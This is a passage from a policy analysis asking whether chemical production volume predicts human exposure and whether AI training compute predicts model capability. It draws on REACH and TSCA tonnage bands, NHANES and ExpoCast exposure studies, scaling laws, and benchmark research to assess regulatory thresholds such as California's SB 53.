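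Rudén and Hansson also worry about substances without data. European classification and labelling rules treat an untested substance like one that passed its tests, so both are sold without a warning. A customer choosing between an ingredient with a warning label and an untested one may therefore pick the more dangerous one. The break-even formula leaves out this risk. Rudén and Hansson would extend the 10-tonne requirements down to one tonne and put a symbol on products that lack basic toxicity data.

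There is some evidence that hazards go undetected in the lowest tonnage band. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) counted 5,744 substances with full registrations only at 1 to 10 tonnes. Of these, 85 (1.5 percent) met the criteria for known or presumed causes of cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Of the 3,520 substances that companies had registered both in that band and above 10 tonnes, 209 (5.9 percent) met them. More testing above 10 tonnes probably explains part of the difference, though the two groups may also contain different kinds of substance.

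*How many mutagens are missed under REACH* (2025) compared low-tonnage registrations with computer predictions. Only about a quarter of the substances that the models flagged as suspected mutagens had the positive bacterial test that leads to further study. Some of the predictions may be wrong, but the study recommends adding a laboratory test for chromosome damage in cells. At ECHA's list price of €16,518, this test would raise the cost of testing in the lowest tonnage band by about half.

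The cost argument doesn't clearly favour the current rules either. Consultants who studied the lowest band for the Commission found that every option they examined for requiring more data would be worth its cost, although they may have set the costs too low. The Commission held back because of a separate question, whether small companies could afford the tests.

The break-even volume is much lower when a substance is known to be hazardous. The UK government estimated that a chemical safety assessment would cost £17,185 on average for a substance in the lowest volume band that is known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Covering all such registrations below 10 tonnes would cost about £3.7 million. Botham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using cell cultures and computer models to screen substances in the lowest band for long-term effects.

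### Evaluation costs and the price of a training run

Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, applies both arguments to AI. It says that thresholds avoid wasting evaluations on models very unlikely to be dangerous and impose testing only on companies that can afford it.

Developers publish little about what their safety evaluations cost. Suppose that evaluating a model and complying with the law costs $2 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier estimate, the comparison with the training run looks like this:

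| Training compute | Cost of the chips' time | $2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | $1.4 million | 143% |
| 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | 14% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | 1.4% |

The pattern resembles the one for chemicals, but the other half of the argument works differently. More kilograms of a substance mean more harm if it is toxic, whereas more operations don't multiply the harm from a given model. Compute matters because it raises the probability that the model has a dangerous capability at all. The test for AI is therefore:

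probability of a dangerous capability × harm that the evaluation would prevent > cost of evaluation

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold for property damage at $1 billion. For a harm of that size, a $2 million evaluation is worth its cost when the probability of the harm exceeds 1 in 500. A model trained with little compute could still do that much damage if it turned out to have the capability, so a mistake about a small model can be expensive.

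Transformer's point about waste is still reasonable. Evaluating 1,000 small models at $2 million each would cost $2 billion. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the harm, the evaluations would prevent an expected $10 million of harm. But this calculation only compares a full evaluation with no evaluation. A set of automated tests at, say, $5,000 per model would cost $5 million in total, and would be worth it if it caught most of the dangerous models. REACH's bands similarly require fewer tests for smaller quantities.

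### Sparing small AI developers

Transformer also warns that evaluating every model would ruin start-ups and entrench the largest companies. This argument concerns competition. Small developers pose less risk only if their models are less capable or reach fewer people, but a small company may be worse at protecting a model from theft.

Compute is a better guide to ability to pay than tonnage. A tonne of a chemical may sell for €1,000 or €1 million, but developers buy computing time at broadly similar prices, so any company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations has had roughly $140 million to spend. Another $2 million adds only about 1.4 percent to that, even for a company with too little revenue to count as "large" under SB 53. At 10²⁵ operations, $2 million adds 14 percent, so the worry about competition is more serious.

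Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to state the outcome they want before choosing a threshold. If the aim is to protect competition, a government could pay for small developers' evaluations or run them itself, so their models would still be tested.

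## Does production volume predict exposure?

The break-even formula multiplies a chemical's volume by the share of production that people take in. Researchers have estimated this share for nine chemicals by measuring what Americans excrete, and the highest estimate is about 300,000 times the lowest. Because the share varies so much, a regulator can't reliably rank chemicals by exposure from company records alone.

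### Production, release and intake

A chemical reaches people in steps, and some of it drops out at each one. For a whole population over a year:

intake = production × share released × share of the release taken in

A release can be vapour from a factory, a softener seeping out of a vinyl floor, or a cream that someone rubs into their skin. The intake fraction is the share of the released chemical that people take in. Multiplying it by the share of production that is released gives the intake-to-production ratio.

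If a company makes 100 tonnes of a solvent a year, a tenth of it evaporates, and people breathe in one part in 100,000 of the vapour, they take in 100 grams (100,000 kg × 0.1 × 0.00001), or 1 part per million (ppm) of the amount produced. If a second company makes one tonne of the same solvent for hand cream, all of it goes onto skin, and a tenth soaks in, people take in 100 kg. People therefore take in a thousand times as much solvent from the second company, although it produces a hundredth as much.

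Volume measures only the first term, and it sets a very loose ceiling on intake. A company may make up to 10,000 kg of a chemical a year under the low-volume exemption. Spread evenly over about 340 million Americans, that is roughly 80 micrograms per person per day. In the mid-2000s, the average American took in about 71 micrograms a day of di(n-butyl) phthalate, a plastic softener, when companies made or imported around 10,000 tonnes of it a year. So a chemical under the cap could, in principle, reach people in the same amounts as one with a thousand times its volume.

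Production volume predicts intake well if it varies between chemicals far more than the two shares do, and badly if the shares vary more.

### A model in which intake follows emissions

*Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment* (Arnot, Brown and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence that production volume predicts exposure. It models how 12,619 organic chemicals would spread through the air, water, soil and food of a standard region of 100,000 square kilometres. The model uses properties such as how fast a chemical breaks down and whether it dissolves more readily in fat than in water, and it includes uptake by fish and farm animals. It then adds up how much of the chemical a resident would breathe, drink and eat.

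In this model, doubling the emissions of a chemical doubles the intake. Estimated emissions ranged from about 5 grams to 180,000 tonnes a year, or more than 30 billion to one. The intake fraction varied much less, by about 10 million to one. The emission rate was also the largest source of uncertainty in the estimates of actual exposure, so better emission figures would improve those estimates more than better data on any chemical property.

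These results support using emissions to predict exposure, but they support using production only indirectly. Arnot and colleagues had no measured emissions for most of the chemicals, so they combined production estimates with the EU's default release factors. Those factors are deliberately set high, especially for chemicals that factories convert into other substances on site. The team judged that a typical chemical's true emission rate could be up to 500 times higher or lower than they estimated. A company's production records would remove some of that uncertainty, but they would not show how much of the chemical escapes.

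The proportional relationship is also built into the model, so it would appear whatever the measured intakes were. The study did not compare its estimates with measurements. The calculation covers only chemicals that travel through the outdoor environment. It leaves out workplaces, indoor air and the direct use of products such as cosmetics, so a chemical in skin cream counts only once it has washed down the drain and come back in water or food.

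### Nine chemicals measured in urine

Nazaroff, Weschler and colleagues (2012), in *Intake to Production Ratio*, instead estimated people's intake of chemicals from urine tests. The tests came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regularly test blood and urine from a sample of the population. The team used results for people aged six and over, mostly from 2005 and 2006, to estimate the average person's intake. For triclosan, an antibacterial agent, they assumed that 57 percent of what people swallow leaves in the urine and scaled up the measurement accordingly. They then divided the intake of each chemical by the amount that companies had made or imported per person, which they took mainly from reports to the EPA.

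| Chemical | Production, grams per person per day | Rank | Intake, micrograms per person per day | Rank | Ratio, ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 9.8 | 1 | 5.6 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate | 0.82 | 2 | 550 | 2 | 670 |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate | 0.30 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 120 |
| Di(n-butyl) phthalate | 0.094 | 5 (tied) | 71 | 6 | 760 |
| para-Dichlorobenzene | 0.094 | 5 (tied) | 97 | 5 | 1,040 |
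| Diethyl phthalate | 0.094 | 5 (tied) | 730 | 1 | 7,700 |
| Triclosan | 0.014–0.044 | 7 | 350 | 4 | 8,000–24,000 |
| Di(isobutyl) phthalate | 0.0030 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 6,800 |
| Methyl paraben | under 0.0021 | 9 | over 380 | 3 | over 180,000 |

American companies made or imported at least 4,600 times as much bisphenol A as methyl paraben, yet people took in at least 68 times as much methyl paraben as bisphenol A. This is because methyl paraben is a preservative in food, cosmetics and medicines, so people eat it or put it on their skin. By contrast, manufacturers turn more than 90 percent of bisphenol A into polycarbonate plastic and epoxy resin, where it becomes part of the material and only traces come loose.

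A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It is calculated from the squared differences between each item's two ranks. For the nine chemicals in the table, these add up to 142, compared with an average of about 120 for unrelated orderings. With a correction for the three tied chemicals, the rank correlation between production and intake is −0.20. Chemicals with larger volumes tended, if anything, to have smaller intakes.

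That figure depends heavily on single chemicals. Removing bisphenol A changes it to +0.15, and removing both bisphenol A and methyl paraben changes it to +0.33. With only nine chemicals, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about +0.7 or below about -0.7. The table therefore can't show whether the true correlation is slightly positive or slightly negative. The spread of the ratios is much firmer evidence, because it is far larger than any plausible measurement error.

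### Ten tonnes at two different ratios

Producing 10,000 kg of a chemical leads to more than 1,800 kg of intake at methyl paraben's ratio of intake to production. The same intake would require about 3 million tonnes of production at bisphenol A's ratio, roughly three times the amount of bisphenol A that the United States made and imported in a year.

This example illustrates the arithmetic, but the EPA is unlikely to receive such an application. TSCA does not cover food, medicines or cosmetics, so a preservative used only in those would never need a low-volume exemption. The law does cover the ingredients of laundry detergents and air fresheners, which also go into people's homes. The EPA's review of each application is meant to catch uses with high exposure.

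The comparison is more troubling for REACH, whose bands have no such review. One tonne of a substance with methyl paraben's ratio falls in the lowest band and leads to 180 kg of intake, while a thousand tonnes of a substance with bisphenol A's ratio falls in the highest band and leads to 0.6 kg. REACH would require the most data on the second substance, although people take in 300 times as much of the first.

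### Weak points in the figures

The production figures are much less precise than the urine tests. Companies had to report a chemical to the EPA only if they handled at least 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) a year, and the EPA often published only a broad range. Nazaroff and colleagues used the middle of the range, which could be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 for five of the nine chemicals. The last national figure for triclosan was from 1998, so they projected it forward.

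The ratio for methyl paraben is the least certain. Its production figure is an upper limit, which by itself would make the true ratio higher than 180,000 ppm. But the EPA's reporting system covers industrial chemicals, so the figure may leave out much of the methyl paraben used in food, cosmetics and medicines, in which case 180,000 ppm is too high. Even if production were ten times the reported limit, the ratio would be about 18,000 ppm, or 30,000 times that of bisphenol A.

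The choice of chemicals matters more. The CDC tests for chemicals it already has reason to look for, and the researchers concentrated on those common in household products. A chemical made in small amounts is unlikely to be included unless people take in a good deal of it. The sample therefore probably has too few chemicals with both low volume and low intake, which would make volume look like a worse predictor of exposure than it is.

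None of the nine is a low-volume chemical, either. Companies have to supply at least 40 tonnes of methyl paraben a year, four times the exemption's cap, for about 300 million Americans to take in 380 micrograms each a day.

### When volume does track exposure

Production volume is a better predictor of how exposure to a single chemical changes over time. Nazaroff and colleagues describe research in which German university students' yearly intake of di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate, the main softener for vinyl, closely followed national production from 1988 to 2004. Other researchers found the same for di(n-butyl) phthalate. In the United States, the ratios for five phthalates changed by an average of only 34 percent between 2001–2002 and 2005–2006. If industry keeps using a chemical in the same way, making twice as much of it probably leads to about twice the exposure.

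The ratio can change when a chemical's uses change. For di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate, it was 30 to 60 ppm in Germany and 670 ppm in the United States. The researchers suggest that earlier European restrictions on the chemical's use may explain the difference. The two countries had similar ratios for di(n-butyl) phthalate.

A rise in a substance's production volume is good evidence that exposure to it has grown, which gives some support to REACH's demand for more data as a company expands production. But tonnage bands also compare different substances, such as a new dye, a solvent and a fragrance, whose uses have little in common. Volume is much weaker evidence that one substance reaches people more than another does.

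### The EPA's exposure forecasts

EPA researchers have tested whether production volume predicts exposure in larger samples. In their ExpoCast project, they fit a statistical model to the chemicals that NHANES measures in people, then use it to predict exposure to thousands of chemicals that nobody has measured in people. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation between chemicals that a model explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

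#### First attempt, 82 chemicals

Wambaugh (2013) reported in *High Throughput Heuristics Can Forecast Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals* that a single yes-or-no fact, whether people meet the chemical in or around the home, predicted exposure poorly, with an R² of 0.10. Adding production volume raised the R² only to 0.12, too little to justify a more complicated model by the team's criterion. The team also multiplied production volume by the results of two models of how chemicals spread outdoors, one of which Arnot and colleagues had used. On their own, these two predictors gave R² values of 0.04 and 0.06. Wambaugh noted that most of the chemicals found at detectable levels were not high-volume ones.

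The comparison put the outdoor models at a disadvantage. Wambaugh (2019) later acknowledged in *The Systematic Empirical Evaluation of Models (SEEM) framework* that the team had judged them on all the chemicals, including many that people encounter mainly in household products. A model of chemicals in rivers and air can't be expected to predict how much of a shampoo ingredient gets through the skin.

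#### Four kinds of use and one volume

For the second attempt, the team looked for easily available facts that would predict exposure. The candidates included kinds of use and physical properties such as vapour pressure, along with two columns of random numbers as a check against flukes. As Wambaugh reported in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project* (2014), the best model had five descriptors:

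- use in both consumer products and industrial processes
- use in industrial processes but not in consumer products
- use as an active ingredient in pesticides
- use as an inactive ingredient in pesticides
- total production volume.

Together, the five descriptors gave an R² of about 0.5 across 106 chemicals. The same five worked for every group the team examined, including children aged 6 to 11, according to *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014), an American Chemical Society summary. The first four are yes-or-no facts that a manufacturer would normally know about its own product. Because the R² is for all five combined, it doesn't show how much production volume contributed. The earlier test suggests a small contribution, although it used fewer chemicals and a cruder description of use.

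The team applied the model to 7,968 chemicals. For 4,182 of them, the database recorded none of the four uses, so production volume was the only descriptor that could distinguish them. The EPA also had no production figures for many chemicals.

A few facts about how a chemical is used help predict exposure only if they are the relevant facts. For bisphenol A, the model's central estimate was 25 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight, close to the 35 that other researchers had calculated from urine. For triclosan, the estimate was about 2,000 times too low. The database listed triclosan as an active pesticide ingredient because it kills bacteria. People take in very little of most such ingredients, but they put triclosan in their mouths with toothpaste.

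#### The pathway model

*Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population* (Ring, Arnot and colleagues, 2019) sorted chemicals into four pathways by which they reach people: consumer products, diet, pesticides used away from the home, and other industrial releases. A chemical could belong to several pathways. The study combined 13 predictors, including production volume, and used each only for the pathways where it was relevant. The combined model had an R² of about 0.8 for 114 chemicals. On average, the intake of a chemical in consumer products was 145 times that of a chemical outside all four pathways, and the intake of a chemical in the diet was 21 times as high.

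The increase from 0.5 to 0.8 probably overstates how much the models improved. The later sample includes chemicals measured in blood as well as urine, so its highest intake is about a trillion times its lowest, compared with about a million times in the earlier sample. A wider range can raise the share of variation a model explains even if its predictions are no more accurate. Both figures also measure how well each model fits the chemicals used to build it, and the models would probably do less well on new ones.

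Wambaugh used a version of the same model to give separate results for volume in each pathway. A coefficient of 0.38 means that a chemical whose volume is one standard deviation above average has an intake 0.38 standard deviations higher, with the other predictors held constant.

| How people meet the chemical | Chemicals measured | Coefficient for volume | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
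| Diet | 22 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Products used at home | 45 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Pesticides used away from the home | 88 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Other industrial releases | 34 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Only the result for pesticides is clearly different from zero. That makes sense because farmers spread nearly all of a pesticide on fields, so the share released hardly varies. When Ring and colleagues tested volume alone, it was also associated with higher intake for consumer products. The link disappeared once they included models based on what each product contains and how people use it, which suggests that volume had been a proxy for those factors.

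The result for industrial releases is more surprising, because Arnot's model implies that volume should matter for this pathway. But the result is based on only 34 chemicals, and some were persistent pollutants that people still carried in their blood long after production had stopped.

Poor data also weaken all these correlations. The EPA publishes volumes in wide bands, such as 1 to 10 million pounds. Companies can keep their volumes secret, and Ring and colleagues filled those gaps with the average. They also assumed 12,500 pounds a year for every chemical missing from the EPA's list. *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health* (Vandenberg, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) names confidential business information as one reason regulators lack exposure data. A regulator who sees the true volumes could expect somewhat better predictions.

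The assumed volume of 12,500 pounds applied to most of the chemicals in the EPA's library. When the team raised it to just under 25,000 pounds, the number of chemicals whose typical intake might exceed 0.1 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight rose by only about 4 percent, from 1,880 to 1,962.

The EPA still relies on this work. According to the *CCD Help Pages*, the guide to its online chemical database, exposure predictions for the whole US population come from the pathway model, and those for particular age groups and sexes come from the simpler one. *Exposure Prioritization (Ex Priori)* (Hubbard, Ring and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer screening tool that ranks 1,108 chemicals by people's exposure from using 228 types of consumer product.

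### Volume with a few facts about use

Volume alone is a poor predictor of how exposure differs between chemicals. Adding a few facts about how people use a chemical improves the prediction considerably. Volume would probably predict exposure better across all chemicals in commerce, which range from a few kilograms a year to millions of tonnes, than it does among the fairly common ones that the CDC measures.

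These studies don't show how well production volume predicts exposure near the legal thresholds. A chemical made at less than 10,000 kg a year falls below the EPA's reporting limit of 25,000 pounds, so the models do not distinguish between production of 50 kg and 9,000 kg. NHANES may also miss the people with the highest exposures, such as workers who handle a chemical every day.

Nazaroff and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of information by assigning each chemical a typical ratio for its main use and multiplying that ratio by the chemical's production volume. The ratios below are their rough estimates, and the other columns follow from them.

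| Main use | Typical ratio, ppm | Intake from 10,000 kg | Volume that leads to 10 kg of intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten in food | Close to 1,000,000 | Close to 10,000 kg | 10 kg |
| Personal care products used on the body | 10,000–100,000 | 100–1,000 kg | 100–1,000 kg |
| Sprays and pesticides used indoors | 100–10,000 | 1–100 kg | 1–100 tonnes |
| Additives in plastics | 1–1,000 | 10 grams to 10 kg | 10–10,000 tonnes |

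A law designed to keep exposure similar at every threshold would need a much lower cut-off for face creams than for plastics. It would also have to hold companies to the use they declared, as the EPA's exemptions already do. Even then, the ratio for plastic additives varies a thousandfold, so a regulator would still have to ask how firmly the plastic holds the additive.

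## Does training compute predict capability?

For a given training method, compute predicts very accurately how well a language model will guess the next word of a text. It predicts scores on broad exams less well. There is little direct evidence that it predicts the capabilities legislators worry about most, such as helping someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on compute predicting all three.

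### Scaling laws for prediction error

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln(p), and the loss is the average of these errors. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of about one in seven would have a loss of 1.94, because e^1.94 is about 7.

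A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that remains for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Compute is not in the formula, but it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer that increases both also increases compute. The first row below describes Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test the law. The other two rows are calculated from the formula.

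| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the avoidable error, so the gains shrink but continue. The result also depends on how the developer divides the compute between model size and training data. Training a model with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens takes as many operations as training Chinchilla, but the predicted loss is higher, at 1.98. A well-balanced run would reach the same loss with about a third of the compute.

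The constants are specific to one architecture and one collection of text, and they change with better data or methods. The trend still appears across very different models. Erben and colleagues show the losses of 231 language models and describe their correlation with pre-training compute as strong.

### From prediction error to tasks

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, but it does not predict which tasks the model will be able to do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an addition problem. A model that gives the right digit a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0023, about a thirtieth of the improvement between the first two rows of the table.

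Scores on most tests rise with compute. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) reports this pattern for finding relevant documents. The study gave the models the same light training on one standard dataset before testing, because the leading models on the benchmark had already been trained on its training data. That makes it easier to attribute differences in score to pre-training.

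Not every benchmark score rises with training compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested small models on eleven benchmarks, and scores on eight of them rose with compute by well over their standard error. Scores on COPA also rose, but it has only 100 questions, so they were too noisy to use. Scores fell on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the models still got only 50.8 percent correct at 10²⁰ operations, when guessing would get 50 percent. Much larger models do well on WinoGrande, but a researcher could not have predicted that from these results alone.

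#### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes many tasks on which models did poorly until training compute passed a certain level. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same improvement at about 10²³ operations.

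Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a long answer counts only when every part is right, steady progress on the parts looks sudden in the total. The arithmetic is simple for a task with 20 independent steps:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
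|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The reply helps forecasters, who can measure success on individual steps and predict the improvement. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because a cyberattack that needs 20 successful steps does no harm if only 19 succeed. Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. A compute threshold can't mark that point for every task, since even on the same arithmetic problems, one of the two families of models needed five times as much compute as the other before it improved.

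### Exam scores of 809 models

The most detailed recent evidence for the proxy comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted this equation:

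ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for the fact that no model can score above 100 percent. The terms for period and developer separate the effect of compute from general progress in the field and from the methods of particular companies. The remainder is the part of a model's result that compute, period and developer don't explain.

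The estimate of b is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent. The standard error of 0.19 gives a 95 percent range of roughly 39 to 58 percent for the new score. The effect was weaker among large models, the ones compute thresholds are meant to catch. Mertens and colleagues split the models of ten major developers at the median compute. A tenfold increase raised a score of 30 percent to about 56 percent in the smaller half but to only 41 percent in the larger half.

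Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models and 45 percent among the major developers' models. In the full sample, compute, period and developer together left 47 percent of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that many entries are further-trained versions of the same base models, with 770 of the entries coming from only 211 base models. The team generally gave each version the compute of its base model, and compute can't explain differences between versions with the same figure.

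#### The best models

The study claims that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. That figure comes from dividing the fitted score of a single top model among the terms of the equation, whereas the 32 percent describes differences among hundreds of models. The study uses the same method to break down the rise from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent.

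| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Remainder for the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

These figures imply that the extra compute should have produced a larger improvement than it did, so GPT-4.5 gained unusually little from it. But OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. For large closed models, the team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so the study's figure is 7 to 32 times too high if Epoch AI is right.

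With Epoch AI's range and the same value of b, compute would contribute between 1.7 and 2.3 of the 2.5. Its contribution would no longer exceed the total, but would still be far larger than that of any other source. The team also found the same pattern when it repeated its analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. The main conclusion seems sound, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

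#### Differences in efficiency

Mertens and colleagues also compared how efficiently models turn compute into exam scores. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 186. Even the smaller factor exceeds the gap between the EU and US thresholds, so an efficient model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could score as well as an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁶.

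The factor of 41 is uncertain because the calculation divides a difference in scores by b before converting it into compute. The same difference in scores would correspond to a factor of about 1,200 if b were at the low end of its range, and still about 12 if b were at the high end.

### Guesses about the largest models

Developers rarely disclose the training compute of the most capable models, which makes these models the hardest to use as evidence. When it can, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's size and training data, because an estimate from chips requires an assumption about utilisation. It also labels its estimates by reliability. For example, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and labels the figure "speculative". Outsiders can't tell from this estimate whether the model exceeded the American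 threshold.

Some training-compute estimates are also based partly on benchmark scores. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI worked backwards in part from the model's scores to the compute that would normally produce them. This is a reasonable way to estimate a missing figure, but using that estimate to test whether compute predicts scores is circular and will make the relationship look stronger than the evidence justifies.

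In October 2026, Google DeepMind, which knows how much compute it used, attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). FutureSearch reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had announced in July the start of its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole from automation, another possible explanation for the score.

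This supports the proxy only modestly. Google named compute and organisation together, so its statement doesn't show how much compute would have achieved alone. Google has also been inconsistent about the rival explanation. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

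### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI developer Cohere, wrote the first full-length critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Capability also depends on data quality, training after the main run, access to tools and model design, and a developer can improve all of these with little extra compute. For example, removing duplicated text from the training data can produce a better model from the same number of operations. More compute occasionally makes a model worse at a task.

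Hooker's main examples are small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But comparing parameters exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the rule of six, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. The better model still used less compute, but the ratio is about 5 to 1, compared with 22 to 1 for parameters.

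Heim and Koessler responded that Hooker raised relevant problems but paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds. If regulators use compute only to select models for closer study, exceptions like Llama 3 8B are tolerable as long as the most capable models usually exceed the threshold.

By 2025 the defenders had also become more cautious. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, attributed the weaker correlation between pre-training compute and capability to newer techniques, such as training on text generated by other models and letting a model reason at length before it answers. They read the research as showing that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

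### A better model from less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest counterexample among leading models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A legal threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

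The difference came from post-training, which follows pre-training on a large body of text. Developers had usually used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to get better results from more post-training compute, by having a model attempt problems and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

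GPT-4.5 may also have been worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, even though Epoch AI's estimates imply that it used at least three times as much training compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at this. Both the compute figures and OpenAI's opinion are outsiders' guesses, though.

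Capability grew faster during a period when the training compute of the best models grew slowly. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

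Scores on Epoch AI's index are uncertain. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 (range 121 to 130) and the later GPT-4o at 129 (124 to 131), so it can't firmly rank the two. Gemini 3 Pro, at 154 (152 to 158), is clearly ahead of both. Unlike kilograms, the index's points are not equal units, so a claim such as "twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch AI constructed the scale.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. OpenAI was short of time and had not yet learned to apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Once it had, a larger training run would again produce a more capable model. On that view, compute predicts capability well while developers use similar methods, but poorly for a year or two after a new method appears.

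### Computation spent on the answer

A model also performs operations every time someone uses it, about two per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a reply of 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. A reasoning model uses the extra tokens to break a problem into parts, try an approach and check the result. Its training compute stays the same however long it works on a question.

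Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5 percent of attempts. If a hacker runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Repetition works well for hacking because the hacker can see at once whether an attack worked. It works less well for a question whose answer takes months to check in a laboratory, and it doesn't help if the model never succeeds.

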